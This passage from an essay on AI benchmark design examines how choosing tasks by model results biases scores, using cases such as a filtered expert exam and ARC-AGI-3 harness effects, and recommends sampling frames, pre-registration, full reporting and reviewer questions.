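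The paper presents the low scores as evidence of a significant gap between models and experts. The gap was real, since experts wrote thousands of questions that the models could not answer. But the filter guaranteed low scores for the models that had screened the questions. Those models would have scored just as low even if they had been able to answer 95% of all the questions the experts thought of. According to *ReThinker* (2026), human experts average more than 90% on the exam. No similar filter removed the questions that experts could answer, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the gap.

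The exam's other headline finding was that models were badly overconfident, with calibration errors above 70%. The filter inflates this figure too. A model that reports 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but on only the questions it failed, it would show 60% confidence and 0% accuracy. The models of the time may well have been overconfident, but the exam could not measure by how much.

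Scores have since risen. *ReThinker* reports under 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 3, and about 25% for xAI's Grok 4, which is now well behind the best models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on HLE-Diamond, a version of the exam. The lowest early scores may not reflect any knowledge, because about a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and guessing on those alone would earn about 5% if each had five options.

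### ARC-AGI-3 and the score of under 1%

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Players are not told the rules or the goal. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the benchmark's designers target a suspected weakness of current models.

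However, the designers decided which games to keep by testing them with people and random play. The foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that ten members of the public tried each game, which qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The designers also rejected levels that random moves could beat more than once in 10,000 attempts.

This selection makes human performance look better than it is. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people in ten solved each one, which its selection rule guarantees. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

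The models' scores are also easy to misread, because they don't measure the share of games solved. For each level a model completes, it receives

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the model took)²

with a cap slightly above 1. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. Suppose a model finished the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as the human baseline, and nothing else. Its score would be (1/4)² × 1/15, or about 0.4%. At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. They were doing very badly, but they had not necessarily failed more than 99% of the levels.

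In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC's games, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". By then, according to OpenAI, the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The low score was good evidence that the model struggled with the games under ARC's test conditions, but it was a poor guide to the model's general abilities.

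#### A setup can suit a model too

Those conditions mattered a great deal. A *harness* is the software that controls what information a model receives at each step and what it can carry forward to the next. ARC Prize used a simple one, without tools, to give every company's model the same test.

OpenAI found that this harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from a list of moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses both settings in its products, so the harness put them at a disadvantage even though it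 was meant to be neutral.

OpenAI stood to benefit from that conclusion, but ARC Prize has since confirmed the effect on later models. ARC Prize now reports results for both its standard harness and a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own tools for managing memory. The September results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

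| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points on the standard harness and by 2.5 points with adapters. Depending on how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra could do, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The standard harness apparently measures, in large part, how well this model performs when it loses its reasoning between moves.

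OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% in its opening summary. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. The higher score is better evidence that the model can learn an unfamiliar game, since customers can use the model with its memory intact. The standard score shows how models compare under one shared interface, so an advertisement that ranks rivals should include it.

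The adapter contains no advice about ARC's games. Other harnesses include such advice, which can make the score almost worthless as evidence about the model. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another.

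Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report about 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens in the game. They also used Fable to rerun every game on which Opus scored below 80 and kept the higher score, which raises the total. The result shows that a good method can make existing models perform much better. But the public games are easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses for official scores, and anyone building a harness can study them.

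#### What the rise showed

The change of harness does not explain the whole rise. On the standard harness, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even once AI could finish the games.

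This was real progress on games the models had not encountered before, and anyone who took the March scores as a sign of a lasting limit was wrong within six months. But it does not mean that AI became 60 or 70 points better at everything. The designers had picked an area where models were unusually weak, so the models had unusually large room to improve, much as A's successor gains more on the questions A failed than on the whole pool.

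Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of game. The foundation suspects that they trained, deliberately or not, for the two earlier versions of ARC. Google's Gemini 3, for example, correctly used ARC's code numbers for colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them. The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, which makes narrow preparation harder but cannot rule it out.

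Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If its designers again choose tasks that current models cannot do, a low first score will be unsurprising and should not count as a setback for AI.

### When a benchmark of failures is useful

Such benchmarks can measure differences that are hard to see on an easier test. Suppose an older model solves 900 of 1,000 questions, and two new models both solve those 900. One also solves 60 of the remaining 100, and the other solves 80. They score 96% and 98% on the full test, but 60% and 80% on the 100 hard questions, which cost a tenth as much to run. The comparison is fair as long as neither model is more closely related to the older one.

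Hard tests also help people find out why a model fails, because low scores give them a reason to look. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored under 1%, and traced their failures to three recurring patterns. OpenAI says the foundation's analysis of GPT-5.5 prompted the investigation that uncovered the harness problem.

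What a benchmark of failures can support depends on the claim:

| Claim | Does the score support it? |
|---|---|
| The model has a weakness | Yes, if it fails again on a second run, the answer key is right and the setup is not to blame |
| The model solves a given share of such problems | No, because the makers deleted problems it could solve |
| One model is better than another | Not if the makers filtered the questions with either model or a close relative |
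| A new model has improved by a given amount | It may show the direction of change, but it exaggerates the size |

Makers of filtered tests could support more of these claims by keeping the questions they filter out. In the example with 1,000 questions, A's successor scored 42% on the 400 that survived the filter. It would score about 89% on a random sample of the 600 removed questions. Weighting the two scores by group size gives 0.4 × 42 + 0.6 × 89, or about 70%, which is the successor's true score on the whole pool.

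## Choosing tasks by a rule and reporting the choice

Choosing tasks after seeing a model's results biases its score, upward if evaluators keep only the tasks it solves and downward if they keep only the tasks it fails. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing tasks with a rule that anyone could apply without knowing how any model performs, and by publishing the rule along with every task it selected.

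Bean and colleagues used such a rule to find the 445 language-model benchmarks in their review. They started with all 46,114 articles from six leading conferences over several years and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a small language model to cut these to 522, and 29 experts then applied four written criteria to the remaining articles. Anyone can repeat these steps, and the team reports that the rule misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

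Few of the benchmarks they reviewed were made this carefully. Only 7.0% relied on random sampling alone, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the uncertainty is too small to change the conclusion that good practice is uncommon.

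Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability being tested, test nothing else, choose representative questions, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for leaks into training data, use statistics, study the errors, and justify the test's relevance. They suggest printing the checklist in an appendix and explaining every item skipped. The checklist doesn't cover who should choose the tasks or when the task list becomes final. Both matter a great deal when the people who make a test also build models.

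### State the claim and what would count against it

In the first step, which takes an afternoon, the evaluator writes down the claim, divides the range of tasks it covers into parts, and specifies a result that would refute it. For example, "This model can do an accountant's work" becomes testable when the evaluator adds "and we will withdraw the claim if accountants prefer a colleague's work in more than 60% of blind comparisons".

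For contested abilities, Bean and colleagues recommend also saying what does not count. Repeating memorised answers, for example, is not reasoning.

This step fails when the claim is so loose that any result would fit it. A quick check is to ask a colleague to invent scores that would disprove the claim. The step also fails when the claim is narrow in the body of the paper but broad in the abstract, as happened with symbolic integration.

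### Find a list that someone made for another purpose

The next step is to find a sampling frame. The best frames come from people who had no interest in testing AI, such as the government statisticians who classify jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used such a frame to build a test of paid work. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This gave 44 of the 831 occupations with wage data, and workers in those 44 earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

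To decide which occupations were mainly digital, the team had GPT-4o classify every task listed for each occupation in O\*NET as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight. The selection therefore depended partly on a model's judgement, but not on any model's score.

The rule covers only the choice of occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work, and matched them to O\*NET's task list to check coverage. Other professionals rated the tasks 4.4 out of 5 for representativeness. This is reassuring about the individual tasks, but it doesn't show that the mix is representative. A lawyer asked for examples of legal work may well think first of tasks that end in a finished document. The team could have reduced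 this risk by drawing O\*NET tasks at random and asking the professionals for an example of each.

When no ready-made list of tasks exists, the evaluator has to build one. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), published by Stanford researchers in 2022, did this with a grid. It described each scenario by its task, kind of text and language, then crossed 16 core scenarios with seven measures, including accuracy, fairness and efficiency. The researchers could fill 87.5% of the resulting cells. A grid makes gaps in testing easy to see. Before HELM, the average model in the study had been tested on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common.

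The other two designs in the table below draw on existing data. Shchur and colleagues assembled the forecasting benchmark fev-bench from public collections, Kaggle competitions and specialist repositories. Of its 96 datasets, 40 had rarely or never been used to evaluate pretrained models. The UCR archive of time series grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 128 in 2018. Its maintainers have always accepted any donated dataset, but few people have donated one.

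| Design | Where the tasks come from | What is missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | High-wage digital occupations in large US sectors | Manual work, teamwork, proprietary software |
| HELM | A grid of tasks, kinds of text and languages | Most languages other than English |
| fev-bench | Public forecasting datasets | Private data; nature has 5 of the 96 datasets |
| UCR archive | Donations and the maintainers' own data | Data that raise privacy concerns |

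Dau and colleagues acknowledge that the archive has many datasets on insects, arrowheads and stars because those subjects interest its founder, Eamonn Keogh, and many outlines of leaves and fish because a cheap scanner can produce them. They advise running the whole archive, which stops authors from choosing among its datasets, but the results still depend on which datasets the maintainers chose to include.

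### Write inclusion rules that ignore results

A rule such as "sectors above 5% of GDP" is easy to check, because two people who apply it to the same statistics will get the same list. A goal such as "cover a diverse range of domains" leaves far more to judgment. Shchur and colleagues mostly state goals of this kind, but they also follow a stricter rule that other benchmark makers could copy, which is to avoid reusing a dataset with several forecast lengths. The older long-range collection, which includes the electrical-transformer data, has 36 tasks made from nine datasets in this way, so each dataset counts four times.

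Some rules for choosing tasks depend on earlier results even though they don't mention them. "Challenging", "not yet saturated" and "leaves room for improvement" all mean that current models do badly. "Has a known solution" can mean that an existing program found the solution, as with the forward-generated integrals, which were included only if SymPy could solve them. An evaluator who needs difficult tasks can more safely choose them by how long people take to solve them, or by the level of the exam they come from.

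Rules for choosing tasks are easy to write but can be hard to follow, since even a good rule will sometimes include a dull task and exclude an excellent one. An evaluator who makes an exception should record it, because a few exceptions in a benchmark of 20 tasks can determine which model scores highest.

### Decide who chooses

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, by the statistician Anne-Laure Boulesteix and colleagues, sets three conditions for a neutral study. The paper must focus on the comparison itself and not promote a new method. The authors must be reasonably neutral, which includes knowing the competing methods about equally well. They must also choose the datasets, methods and measures in a rational way.

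The condition about equal knowledge is easy to overlook, but someone with no stake in either method can still run one of them badly. OpenAI's team tried to avoid this by running Anthropic's Claude through its consumer interface, where it had extra tools for creating files. Graders compared unlabelled work, although they could sometimes guess its source, for example when Grok's output included its name, as it occasionally did.

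OpenAI had a stake in the results of GDPval because it both built the test and entered its own models. But a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than an expert's. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not choose tasks to suit its own models. Independent task selection would be stronger evidence, because nobody knows how large Claude's lead would have been on tasks chosen by someone else.

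It is hard to find neutral people to choose the tasks, partly because a comparison without a new method brings little prestige. Epoch AI found Thomas Bloom, who picked its 68 Erdős problems before anyone ran a model on them. When no neutral person is available, letting rivals nominate tasks is an easier alternative.

### Fix the list, the weights and the settings before running

Pre-registration means putting the task list and the planned analysis in a dated public record before running any experiments. Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried this in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers judged proposals that contained no results, and researchers whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments.

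The record has to name the tasks and specify what they include and how they are run. Dehghani and colleagues describe how researchers used the same collection of Atari games in incompatible ways. Papers differed in whether they tested 49 games or 57, and in whether a training episode ended when the game was over or when the player lost a life. A researcher who leaves such details open can choose them later to favor a particular model.

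The method of averaging needs fixing too. fev-bench reports a win rate, which counts how often a model beats the others, and a skill score, which measures how much it reduces the error of a simple baseline. These can disagree. Suppose that model A's error is 2% below B's on 60 tasks and 20% above it on the other 40. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but its error is about 6% higher overall when the ratios are averaged geometrically, as fev-bench does:

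0.98^0.6 × 1.20^0.4 ≈ 1.06

An evaluator can weight tasks without noticing. The public part of GDPval has five tasks for each occupation, so a plain average gives a small occupation as much influence as one with ten times as many workers. Equal weights are defensible for comparing models, but they are a poor way to estimate how much of the economy's work models can do. An evaluator who wants that estimate should set the weights by employment or wages in advance.

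Pre-registration is easier to cheat on in machine learning than in medicine, because a clinical trial takes years, while a researcher can run a benchmark overnight and register the plan in the morning. One defence is to register the sampling frame, the model version and the number of tasks, then draw the tasks using a random number that does not exist yet, such as next week's national lottery result. The evaluator still has to trust that nobody ran the entire frame beforehand, though that would be costly for a frame of thousands of expensive tasks.

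### Report every task and limit the claim

Publishing all the results takes almost no extra work once the runs are finished. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, asks for a single file with one row for every pair of system and task, recording the outcome, the date and the software used. Readers can then reweight the tasks, look for duplicates, and check whether a subset was unusually favorable to one model.

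The report should also list the tasks that the evaluator dropped, with reasons, and the runs that failed. When a model crashes on a fev-bench task, Shchur and colleagues give it the baseline's score. This is better than leaving the task out, but a model that would have done worse than the baseline gains by crashing. Readers therefore need to know how many of a model's scores are the baseline's. Dau and colleagues suspect that some researchers hid their choice of tasks by not citing the UCR archive, after promising to test on all of it and then not doing so.

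Shchur and colleagues resample the tasks in fev-bench to show how much a comparison depends on which tasks are included. They draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, allowing repeats, and recompute the comparison. They do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If one model leads across that whole range, its lead doesn't depend on a few tasks. But resampling uses only tasks already in the benchmark. Energy, cloud computing and retail supply 66 of fev-bench's 96 datasets, so most resampled versions will have a similar mix.

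The last step is to limit the claim to the range of tasks sampled. For GDPval, an accurate claim would cover self-contained computer work in 44 large, mostly digital US occupations, with full instructions supplied. Patwardhan and colleagues list these limits, and they tested the effect of the last one. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, on average, so that it had to work out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. Workers often have to discover what a task involves, so the main score probably overstates how well GPT-5 would have done in an office.

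The number of tasks also limits the claim. With 220 public tasks, the standard error of a model's overall win rate is at most about 3.4 percentage points, but the standard error for a single occupation, with only five tasks, can reach 22 points. The public tasks can therefore support a claim about this kind of work in general, but hardly one about a particular occupation, such as nursing or law.

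### Shrinking a benchmark can preserve its bias

Running every task is expensive, particularly for agents that use tools over many steps. According to Ndzomga, testing one agent on seven common benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800, and a single run of GAIA, one of the seven, has cost as much as $2,829. People therefore look for a smaller set of tasks that gives the same ranking.

In greedy selection, the evaluator takes the results of agents that have already run the whole benchmark and picks the task that best predicts their overall scores, then repeatedly adds whichever task most improves the prediction. This is risky because there are usually more tasks than agents. Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, had 300 tasks and results for 22 agents. With so many tasks to pick from, some will match the ranking of those 22 agents by coincidence, and the match won't extend to the next agent.

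Ndzomga tested this on eight benchmarks by using some agents' results to choose tasks and then predicting the ranking of other agents. Some tests held out agents at random, some held out every agent that used a particular harness, and some held out agents submitted later. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the full benchmark across these tests. All three methods kept the same number of tasks.

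| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Greedy selection | Random draw (average) | Medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| GAIA | 77 of 165 | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 of 50 | 0.881 | 0.903 | 0.920 |
| USACO | 81 of 307 | 0.886 | 0.924 | 0.938 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 27 of 50 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.944 |
| CoreBench Hard | 14 of 45 | 0.869 | 0.780 | 0.901 |
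| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.612 | 0.808 | 0.921 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.753 | 0.364 | 0.736 |

Greedy selection did worse than the average random draw on five of the eight benchmarks. It did best on Terminal-Bench, where it could learn from 101 agents using 23 harnesses. This is consistent with the explanation that greedy selection overfits when it has few agents to learn from. A single random draw can also do badly, which the averages don't show. The worst draw on Online Mind2Web had a correlation of only 0.543.

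The medium-difficulty method keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solve a task, the task's power to distinguish between agents is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half solve it and 0.09 when one in ten does. On the seven benchmarks with enough medium-difficulty tasks, the method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Ndzomga reasonably recommends it for routine leaderboards.

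But this method also chooses tasks by looking at models' results, and it can hide a new architecture's main strength. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, ten of which require memory over very long inputs, and every current model fails those ten. They don't affect the current ranking, so both greedy selection and the medium-difficulty filter would discard them. If a new design then solves nine of the ten and matches the best existing model on every other task, it leads by nine points on the full benchmark but only ties on the reduced one.

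Ndzomga advises using the reduced set only for rankings, never for claims about absolute ability, and running the full benchmark occasionally and after any large jump in capability. Scores were indeed much harder to predict than ranks. The best methods explained 90% of the variation in full scores when one agent at a time was held out, but only 65% when the harness was new.

Gusev and Zaytsev pick tasks without using the competing models' results. They describe each dataset by features such as its size or the statistical properties of its series. Their simplest successful method starts with the dataset furthest from the average, then repeatedly adds the one least like any already chosen. The method works only if the features reflect what makes models differ. In a simulation with 35 models, informative features reduced the average error in a model's rank from 2.1 places with random choice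 to 1.1. When the features were dominated by noise, the improvement almost disappeared. Noisy features may explain their weak results for recommender systems.

Even this method relies on the full benchmark's ranking being correct. If the full benchmark has too many recall tasks, a smaller version that reproduces its ranking will have the same bias. The evaluator should correct the mix of task types first and then shrink the benchmark, for example by drawing tasks at random within each type.

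### Objections to choosing by rule

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that no list of tasks is free of values, and the same is true of frames. GDPval measures an occupation's importance by its total wages, so it leaves out unpaid care, which a frame based on how people spend their time would rank near the top. But frames aren't all equally arbitrary, because others can criticise a published frame, replace it and rerun the comparison. If the same model leads under both the wage-based and time-based frames, the dispute about values doesn't affect that conclusion. If the leader changes, the evaluator should report both results and say which values favour which model.

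A good sampling frame can still produce a benchmark full of tasks that are easy to grade, because evaluators drop the tasks that are hard to write a scoring rule for. Patwardhan and colleagues avoided much of this bias by paying experts to compare finished work, including slides and videos. This was expensive because each model produced three answers to each of the 220 public tasks, and three people graded each answer. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, at more than an hour each. Their automatic grader is far cheaper and agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. But it can't grade every task, so relying on it alone would bring back the bias towards tasks that are easy to grade. When a type of task is too expensive to grade in full, grading a small random sample of it is much better than leaving it out.

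Researchers could also game the rules by trying ten reasonable inclusion rules and publishing the one that most favours their preferred method. Suppose two methods are equally good and each rule gives an independent estimate of the difference between them, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The best of the ten would show an expected lead of 3.8 points for the preferred method. The gain would be smaller in practice because real rules select overlapping tasks, and researchers can prevent it by fixing a rule in advance.

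Developers can also game a benchmark after publication by tuning their models to its public task list. A sampling frame helps because the evaluator can draw a new random set of tasks from it every year. If a model scores 80% on last year's tasks and 70% on the new ones, about ten points probably come from adaptation to the old list, give or take sampling error. Without a frame, nobody could tell whether the new tasks were harder.

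#### What benchmark-driven research cannot see

A deeper objection is that some work has no suitable benchmark yet. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research ideas need to survive periods when they look useless, and that a field organised around benchmarks abandons too many of them. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it means that a trait evolved for one purpose later serves another, as when jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear.

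One of their examples is the LSTM, a recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. It attracted little attention for years while other methods did better on the benchmarks of the time, but later powered widely used voice assistants. Similarly, researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s.

Every idea that Lotfi and colleagues can name survived, so their examples show only that benchmarks may have delayed good ideas. They concede that lost ideas cannot be observed, and they compare the case for protecting research to the case for protecting species whose value nobody knows. They also point to a narrowing of research topics, but accept that computing costs and industry's influence contributed to it.

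Their argument about the limits of evaluation is stronger. A frame lists work people already do or problems they have already stated, so it cannot include tasks that only a future ability would create. People also disagree about what counts as success for some goals, such as making an AI system "aligned" or "interpretable". Lotfi and colleagues warn that researchers may optimise the first available measure before anyone has checked that it tracks the goal.

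Their remedy is to keep benchmarks and add other routes to publication. For example, a conference could rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark performance, and accept the best of each. This fits well with choosing tasks by rule. Authors should have to demonstrate any claim of general superiority on tasks they did not pick, but they should not need to win on a standard benchmark to publish an odd new idea if they claim nothing more.

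### Questions for a reviewer

Reviewers can make selection bias worse by demanding results on whichever dataset is fashionable. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that anyone who asks for another benchmark should have a reason beyond its being a "must-have" and should consider whether the authors have the resources to run it. The questions below require no new experiments. A single worrying answer may have an innocent explanation, so the reviewer should give the authors a chance to give it.

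| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| What result would have refuted the claim? | The authors can't name one |
| From what list did the tasks come? | "We selected representative tasks", with no list |
| Could a stranger apply the inclusion rules and get the same tasks? | No, or the rules mention difficulty for current models |
| Who chose the tasks, and what did they stand to gain? | The developers of the winning method chose all of them |
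| When did the list, weights and settings become final? | After the first results, or nobody recorded the date |
| Which tasks did the authors run but leave out? | "Some preliminary experiments", without numbers |
| How does a simple lookup or an older method score? | Nobody tried one |
| Does the winner change under another reasonable set of weights? | Yes, and the paper reports only one set |
| If this is a reduced benchmark, how did someone shrink it? | By matching the ranking of existing models, with no recent full run |
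| Does the abstract claim more than the tasks cover? | It names a general ability, and the tasks cover one part of it |
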